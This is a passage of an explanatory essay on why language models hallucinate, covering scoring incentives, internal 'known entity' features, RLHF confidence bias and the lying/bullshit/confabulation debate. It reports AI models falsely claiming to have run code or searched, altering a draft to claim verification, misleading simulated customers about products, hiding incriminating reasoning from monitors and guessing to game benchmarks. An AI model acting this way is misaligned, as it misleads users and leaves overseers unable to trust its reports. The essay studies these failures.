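The model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" about the 200 people. If the training text never does that, $\delta$ rises to 0.2, the bound falls below zero and the theorem no longer rules out an error-free model. But pretraining works against this. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because writers say it when *they* lack a fact, so the model learns little from it about which facts it lacks.

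Nobody can list all the birthdays missing from a model's training data, but a method from Alan Turing can estimate how common they are. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a text mentions birthdays ten times, with four mentions of Einstein's, four of Messi's and one each for two town councillors, the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is roughly 20 percent. The model may well have memorised the councillors' birthdays, but the fact that each appears only once suggests that many people like them are missing from the text.

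Kalai and Vempala used this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later paper extends it to models that answer prompts and can abstain. Its summary is that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The formal definition divides by the number of mentions, though, not the number of people. In the example above, half of the four people appear once, but the rate is 20 percent. The full bound also subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows:

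$$\text{err}\ge \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent with 100 million training examples and 8 percent with a million. With 10,000 examples, the theorem gives no positive minimum.

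This version assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about subjects as often as the training text mentions them. Birthdays follow almost no pattern, but many other facts do. For example, a model can often guess someone's nationality correctly from their name.

The theory does not explain invented references well, though they are the best-known fabrications. Authors publicise their work, so a real article usually appears many times in the training text, on web pages, CVs and other articles' reference lists. The singleton rate for articles should therefore be low. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges this and suggests that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The bound still holds because it is only a minimum, but it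 doesn't explain why models have invented so many references.

The theorem also treats all errors alike. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, records two answers Claude Sonnet 4 gave when asked what "PGGB" stands for. One was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which exists but has different initials. The other was the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist. A gap in what the model had learned could produce either answer, so the theory explains why a model goes wrong but doesn't predict whether it will make a factual error or a fabrication.

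### Scoring that rewards guesses

The theorem applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers, so the theorem does not explain why those answers persist.

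"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that fabrication persists because most tests score an answer as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the grading instructions for the tenth could place it below an answer with factual errors.

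They propose telling the model that it should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With confidence $c$, the expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c>t$. For $t=0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper says 2, which is a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.) The 10 percent guess then earns $0.1-0.9\times3=-2.6$.

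| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Scoring can change both how models rank and how often they guess. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When researchers told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It got 21.8 percent right and 76.7 percent wrong, which put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy even though fewer than one in ten of its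 extra answers were correct.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports an experiment with a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The researchers scored the results by accuracy, then repeated the test with a penalty of 1 that the prompt made explicit. (They worded it as half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive.)

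| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced accuracy and raised the penalised score for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. This is good evidence about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason.

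Some of the results are also hard to explain by incentives alone. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The models must have overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on good estimates, and changing the scoring rule in the prompt doesn't fix either problem. Developers also face much the same leaderboards, yet their models differ greatly in how often they abstain, as in the October 2026 results described earlier.

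More direct evidence that training rewards affect confidence comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which trained models with rewards that depended on both the answer and the model's stated confidence. Rewards that favoured overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce models with the same bias. Rewarding calibration alone isn't enough, however, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated 0 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

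OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, disputes claims that hallucinations are inevitable and that they will disappear as models become more accurate. It argues that a model can always abstain, and that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The researchers agree that web search helps, but note that a right-or-wrong score still rewards a guess when the search fails. They also argue that a few tests designed to measure hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

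They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstained) also don't include hedged answers such as "probably 1987, but check". Scoring that accounts for "I don't know" therefore measures only part of what people want from an honest answer.

### Recognising a name

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it differs between subjects it has information about and subjects it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break these lists down into a much larger set of patterns, each active only occasionally.

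Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Some patterns of activity inside the models appeared almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. For example, the "unknown" pattern appeared for "Michael Joordan" and for a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

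The researchers then strengthened these patterns in the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse nearly every time, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly on average, although in one case it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Altering the model's weights so it could no longer produce the "unknown" pattern cut refusals sharply. The researchers used random patterns as a control.

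These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's own internal signal, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, they show that the patterns influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns with tools trained on the base model, so the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse probably reused a distinction the model had learned in pretraining. The "unknown" pattern also made the parts of the model that retrieve facts about an entity attend less to its name.

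In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features (their word for such patterns) that promote "can't answer" replies seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. Suppressing the same features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes produced uncertain replies. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, unlike in Gemma. The researchers warn that they found only part of the mechanism.

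Their most useful example is an error that nobody induced. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A plausible explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name but lacked information about his papers. The title it gave was more plausible than a random one because he works in the same field.

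An informal follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, gives another reason to separate recognition from knowledge, because a signal that a subject is familiar can't guarantee that the model's stored information about it is true. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity features still worked.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, they compare the score of the best token for starting an answer with that of the best token for starting a refusal:

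$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. These scores are logarithmic, so when one Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the alternative ($e^{3.25}$). The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time, averaged over all models and datasets. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 percent. The components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and the ones that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the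 lean towards answering. Multiplying the output of the answering components by 10 almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but multiplying the output of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced unsupported answers.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their results support this for some questions, since a small program that read the same components chose between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models' own margins did. But a signal that on average separates questions the model should answer from those it should not may be missing on the questions it gets wrong. The questions also differed from those about invented names. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

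### Training on people's preferences

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with it. If people or reward models rate answers lower for expressing doubt, the language model will learn to leave it out.

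*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a reward model to score answers that contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", weakeners, such as "I think", or neither. The average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for those with weakeners. Models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and those trained only on example answers used more weakeners.

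The human ratings were less one-sided. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72 percent of the texts that raters chose and 2.95 percent of those they rejected, so the raters did not favour emphatic certainty, but they were biased against weakeners. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, claims more broadly that RLHF rewards confidence and penalises restraint, and that raters often choose a confident answer with a small error over an accurate hedged one. The ratings support the claim that restraint is penalised better than the claim that confidence is rewarded.

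*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) measured the numerical confidence scores that models give with their answers. RLHF-trained models gave high scores on every dataset tested. Every reward model tested rated answers with high confidence scores above those with low ones, even when the answers were otherwise identical, so answer quality can't explain the difference. OpenAI found a related change in GPT-4, in results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. The model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

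A bias towards plain statements could easily produce overclaims. Readers tend to interpret generic sentences broadly, even ones like "the drug reduces knee pain" that sound more restrained than "the drug definitely works". A reward model that penalises "may" and "this trial suggests" would push a model towards such sentences, even if nobody rewarded exaggeration itself.

Raters' preference for detail could have a similar effect. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters reward answers that look complete. If a model has three solid facts for a biography and raters expect ten, it can fill the gap with invented details or sweeping remarks about the person's influence. This explanation is plausible, but the studies of reward models above measured expressions of confidence, not how far a claim went beyond its evidence, so they don't show that RLHF makes the claims in research summaries broader.

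### One cause or two

The incentive to guess explains fabrication much better than it explains overclaiming. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess or abstain, and right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing. A model summarising a drug trial can also state the result narrowly. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the drug helped the people in the trial, and a 60 percent chance that it helps all adults with arthritis. If a true claim scores one point and a false claim scores zero, the narrow claim would average 0.95 and the broad one 0.60. The narrow claim can never score worse, because if the drug helps all adults with arthritis, it also helps those in the trial. Right-or-wrong grading would therefore discourage this kind of overclaim, even without a penalty for mistakes.

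Training can reward overclaiming when the grader doesn't check how far a claim extends. For example, a rater who hasn't read a trial may accept both an accurate summary and an overstated one, then choose whichever sounds more useful. Preference training is therefore a more likely cause of overclaiming than benchmark scores, since most benchmarks use short answers or tasks such as coding, where scope is rarely an issue.

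Missing knowledge is also a poor explanation for many overclaims. The model that overstated the dulaglutide results had the abstract in its prompt. In Zyskind's experiment, GPT-6 Astra could identify a research question as unstudied when asked directly, but it rarely stated this plainly in its ordinary answers. Entity recognition has little to do with such cases. Neither does the margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because a faithful summary and an exaggerated one can begin with the same word.

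Pretraining contributes to fabrication and overclaiming in different ways. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted to error-free text would still make errors. Overclaims, by contrast, are common in the training text itself. Most of the general science abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study already made generalised claims, and a model that matched such text perfectly would make them just as often.

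The bias against weakeners is the best candidate for a shared cause of fabrication and overclaiming. "I don't know" and "in this small trial" both make an answer sound less satisfying, so training that discourages one may discourage the other. But the two faults don't seem to increase and decrease together. In the analysis reported by UA.News, the newest models almost never cited a nonexistent source, whereas Zyskind found that more capable models had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. Those studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. A better test would compare one open model before and after preference training, asking both versions about invented names and having both summarise the same trials.

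## Lying, bullshit and confabulation

Suppose a student asks a model for reading on social cognitive theory, and it recommends *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior* by Hayes and Gendolla, the book that Li and colleagues could not trace. If no such book exists, the recommendation is a fabrication. "Fabrication" describes the text but not how the model produced it. A person who recommends a nonexistent book might be lying, bluffing or misremembering.

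On the standard philosophical definition, people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. Someone who says the bank is closed while thinking it is open has lied, even if the bank has in fact closed early. Some philosophers drop the requirement that the speaker intend to deceive. A frightened witness who says "I saw nothing", when everyone in court knows otherwise, doesn't expect anybody to believe him, but many people would still call it a lie. Anthropic also leaves out this requirement in its research on detecting lies by models, where a model lies when it generates a statement it believes to be false.

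The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave bullshit its technical meaning in his essay "On Bullshit" (1986). Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters don't care what the truth is, so what they say can be true. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of politicians who may not know whether a statement is true and just want to seem competent. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds a stricter condition: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who pads an essay pretends to report what she has learned when she only wants a good mark.

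Confabulation is a term from neurology. Some patients with damaged memories, when asked what they did yesterday, describe a day at the office although they spent it in hospital. They don't remember the day, so they fill the gap with something plausible, and they believe their own account.

| Act | What it requires | Whether the invented book qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The speaker believes the statement is false and usually wants the listener to believe it | Only if the model had information that the book doesn't exist |
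| Bullshit | The speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true and, on the stricter account, hides this | Only if a program can be indifferent to truth |
| Confabulation | The speaker lacks a memory, fills the gap without meaning to deceive, and believes the result | The gap and the filling fit, but it is unclear whether the model believes anything |

Asking a model whether a source it cited exists doesn't establish what it believed when it cited it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered yes. The conversation already treated the case as real, so "yes" was a likely continuation whatever information the model had.

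Agrawal and colleagues used a better test in "Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?" (2023). They had models produce references, then asked the same models in separate conversations who had written each one. The models tended to name the same authors every time for real works, but often named different ones for invented works. The models therefore had information that could have helped them detect the inventions. But inconsistent answers suggest that a model has no memory of a work, rather than a stored belief that the work doesn't exist. This counts against calling the invented reference a lie and fits the first condition of confabulation.

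### The argument that chatbots bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, rejected both "lying" and "hallucination" in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and "soft" if he has no such intention. Their main argument concerns soft bullshit:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
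2. ChatGPT's developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. True sentences are often likely continuations, so it will be right more often than chance, but only incidentally.
3. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they match its design and aim at being convincing.
4. ChatGPT is therefore indifferent to truth in both cases, and its output is at least soft bullshit.

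The conclusion applies to true answers as well as false ones, because the same process produces both. Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that a rock doesn't care about truth either. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and appears to perform speech acts such as asserting and promising.

They are more tentative about hard bullshit. They argue that if a system's function can count as an intention, then ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker amounts to an attempt to mislead people about what it is. They acknowledge that this step depends on disputed theories of mind. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot that tells users it is an AI system.

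*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to ChatGPT because ChatGPT isn't an agent. Frankfurt's bullshitters neglect the truth in pursuing aims such as winning votes, and a system with no aims can't neglect anything.

The reply about rocks doesn't fully answer this. A program that reads a thermometer every minute and prints a sentence such as "It is 14 degrees in Leeds" has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and its output looks like an assertion. By the first half of step 3 it is bullshitting, although every sentence depends on the actual temperature. Hicks and colleagues could answer that the programmer cared about accuracy and built it accordingly. That is reasonable, but it makes the verdict an empirical question about how developers built a system and whether its output follows the facts.

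Step 2 is open to a similar challenge. It describes pretraining well, but developers now also train models to answer correctly and to abstain, though not always successfully. Models also contain internal information relevant to truth. The patterns that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names affect whether a model answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small program to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity, and it was right 71 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such detectors often failed on simple negations, so the detectors may have been responding to something that merely accompanies truth in the test sentences.

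Even a perfect detector wouldn't refute the charge of bullshit, because a bullshitter may know the truth and ignore it. The charge depends on whether the information affects what the model writes. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. On her account, models with suitable guardrails can avoid this, so the verdict differs from one model to another. This is more useful than a single verdict on all chatbots, since it could distinguish a model that checks a book title in a catalogue from one that doesn't.

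### The case for "confabulation"

The journalist Benj Edwards argued for "confabulation" in the technology magazine Ars Technica in 2023. He acknowledged that ChatGPT doesn't work like a human brain, but thought the word was a better metaphor than "hallucination" because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". The word also implies no intention to deceive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers it too. He has pointed out that healthy people also confabulate, because they remember an event by reconstructing it rather than playing back a recording.

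Hicks and colleagues object that "confabulation" implies something unusual happens when a model is wrong, although it predicts the next token in the same way when it is right. Hinton's point is a good answer, because if people reconstruct accurate memories in the same way as false ones, a shared process is no reason to reject the word. They also object that the word attributes human psychology to a program. This is harder to answer, but it applies to "bullshit" as well.

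Farquhar and colleagues gave "confabulation" a measurable definition in *Nature* in 2024. They used it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they could change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday are a clear example. A false answer that the model gives every time because its training text repeated it doesn't count. This definition is easier to apply than the neurological one because it doesn't depend on what the model believes. However, it would exclude some invented items, such as the nonexistent software packages that recurred in all of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns.

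### A measure of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure Frankfurt's indifference by comparing what a model claims with what it believes. To estimate belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability $p$ that it gives to the option for "true". The model's claim $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

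$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_{1}-\mu_{0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts. The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a customer wants a television with a certain screen, and a shop has four televisions to choose from. The assistant's degrees of belief that each one has that screen are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

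| Claims about the four televisions | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |

The assistant in the first row is honest. The second always states the opposite of what it believes, which Liang and colleagues call lying. The third makes claims that have nothing to do with its beliefs. An honest mistake leaves the index low because the claim still matches what the assistant believes.

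They applied the index to two small Llama models in a simulated shop, before and after preference training (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The customer could see only the prices and asked about one feature, while the assistant had a list of each product's features. They varied the list's entry for that feature of the cheapest product. The table shows the share of answers in which the assistant told the customer that this product had the feature.

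| What the assistant's list said | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting which products had the feature, rather than confusing them about it. This is more direct evidence than the studies of reward models described earlier, because it compares the same models' behavior before and after training.

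The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini label answers for four types of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance, such as a promise that a used car's red paint is sure to turn heads. Paltering is misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant describes an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out the high risk. Weasel words are vague phrases such as "many experts say". Unverified claims, which include fabrications, are confident assertions without evidence. In one example, the list didn't specify whether a microwave had a quick-start button. Before the training, the assistant told the customer so, but afterwards it said the microwave had the button and recommended buying it.

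All four types became more common in the simulated shop, paltering by 57.8 percent and unverified claims by 55.6 percent (probably meaning percentage points). On two other sets of questions, the increases were between 4 and 10 percent. Paltering also did more damage to customers' choices after the training. The evaluations described earlier have a serious gap because they would miss paltering. A checker that splits an answer into claims would mark each one as supported.

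### Objections to the measure

A liar can score as a bullshitter on the index. Dishonest sellers say "yes" about good products because it is true and about bad ones to sell them. Their claims then have little correlation with their beliefs, so the index is high, although each false "yes" is a lie by the standard definition. The Llama models behaved much like this when a feature was marked as missing in their lists. The index is undefined for a seller who says "yes" every time, because there are no denials to average.

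The estimate of belief is also crude. In the simulated shop, the researchers asked the model to choose between "yes, it contains the feature" and "no, it does not", even when the list didn't specify the feature and the right answer was that it was impossible to tell. Any noise in the estimates weakens the correlation and makes a model look more indifferent than it is. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

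Some of the published numbers contradict the formula. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but that correlation should give an index of 0.52. All six published pairs would match if the correlations were a tenth of the printed values, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If the correlations are right, these OpenAI models are much less indifferent than the paper claims.

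Ten people judged each answer against each of the four labels, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The AI judge matched the majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases, and in all cases where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. But its instructions list "might", "could" and "some" as typical weasel words, so it may penalise the hedges that an accurate summary of a small trial needs.

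Many of the test scenarios also tell the model to sell something. One casts it as a car salesperson "trying to sell a red car" that misfires. A model that praises the paint is partly following the prompt. The study therefore shows that rewarding immediate satisfaction can train small models to disregard information they have, but it doesn't show how often leading chatbots do so when they aren't told to sell something.

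### False reports of a model's own work

A model's claims about its own actions, such as having run a program, are the best test of whether the word "lying" ever applies, because the record of what it did is often in the text it is processing. When a model invents a book, by contrast, it may have no information that would contradict the title.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have used one. In one conversation, a tester asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the tester pointed out the error, the model attributed it to a mistake in copying the number. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". Transluce then used another AI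 model to question several OpenAI models, and found that the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and o3) made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Transluce set out to provoke the behaviour, so its results don't show how common it was in ordinary use.

*o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post by the blogger thezvi, calls o3's fabrications lies and collects complaints from users, one of whom wrote that o3 tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. But some of the claims would be strange lies. o3 told another user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The user would have preferred the true answer, so a lie would have gained nothing. A person might well have needed a weekend for the same task, which suggests that the model was continuing the text with what a human worker would say.

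Transluce suggested that missing information could explain some of the excuses. o3 writes out private reasoning before each answer, and OpenAI's system removed that reasoning before the next turn. When a user asked how it had found the number, the model had a fairly literal gap in memory, with access to its answer but not the reasoning behind it. This gap doesn't explain a claim to have run code made in the same turn as the reasoning, because the reasoning is still available then and contains no program output.

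In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a human parallel in a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left, which controlled his speech. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when Anthropic researchers studied how it added 36 and 59. One process in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The patient and the model both seem to have lacked access to the real cause of what they did, so "confabulation" fits both.

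According to a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, a bug in the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. The sums may well have been right, but the model misrepresented the work it had done, which is the deception about one's "enterprise" in Frankfurt's stricter account.

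### How often developers find such reports

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published rates of deceptive answers, meaning answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, it judged 4.8 percent of o3's answers deceptive, compared with 2.1 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. It identified these answers partly by reading the models' reasoning. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. These rates are much higher because the test was designed to expose this behavior.

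OpenAI has estimated rates of misbehaviour in its 2026 models before release by simulating deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take the beginnings of recent real conversations and have the unreleased model write the next answer. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, estimate how common each known kind is, and repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The categories it tracks include lying about tools. Predictions the company commits to beforehand are better evidence than figures it chooses afterwards, but it still runs both measurements itself.

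System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, use the same approach for coding work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes an incident from internal use, listed as misaligned behaviour, in which GPT-5.6 Sol decided to change a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags also cover behaviour other than false reports of work, so the rate of false reports may not have halved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentions "sharply lower rates of fabricating completed work" but gives no numbers.

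The improvement is plausible, but OpenAI chose the tasks, wrote the definitions and ran the monitors. The tasks came from its own staff, who may give clearer instructions and check results more carefully than customers do. OpenAI warns that Astra sometimes recognises that it is being tested. It also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor can still catch a false claim to have run a program by looking for the command in the transcript. But calling that claim a lie requires evidence that the model had registered it as false, which will be harder to find.

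### Which word fits which case

"Confabulation" is the best word for the invented book, provided it means filling a gap and implies nothing about experience or belief. It also fits o3's excuses about reasoning it could no longer access. It doesn't fit the overstated summary of the dulaglutide trial, because the model had no gap to fill.

"Bullshit" is a better word for answers that ignore information the model has, or that the model never checks. It fits the Llama assistants' claims to customers that a product had a feature their lists didn't specify. GPT-6 Astra's overclaims in Zyskind's experiment may also qualify, since its answers rarely stated the model's own judgement plainly. The word doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust if it is applied to everything a chatbot writes, true or false.

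Calling a false statement a lie requires the most evidence. The record must contradict the statement, the model must have used that record correctly elsewhere, and the same false statement must appear when it serves a goal the model was trained or told to pursue. The Llama assistants came close when they claimed features that their lists ruled out, and a coding agent might too if it notes in its reasoning that a test failed and then reports success. The label also requires treating the model's internal information as belief, which philosophers still dispute. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood such as bixonimania meets none of these conditions if it relied on what looked like good evidence, so its answer is an ordinary mistake.

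## Which remedies suit which fault

An editor correcting a model's biography of Lionel Messi would replace the wrong date of birth and delete the "airplane kick." The singing could stay if the text said that nobody has confirmed it, and "the best player in the world" could stay if the text said who thinks so. An overstated trial result should be narrowed to the patients the researchers studied. Each edit requires different information, so a tool that helps with one can be useless for another.

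### Correcting an error

Replacing a wrong fact requires a source that contains the right one. Developers usually provide the source through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds passages from them to the prompt before the model answers. Without retrieval, a model may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure court case. If the prompt contains the database entry for that case, the model only has to copy the year. Retrieval can also correct mistakes the model learned in training, such as naming Edison as the light bulb's sole inventor, as long as the retrieved page is right.

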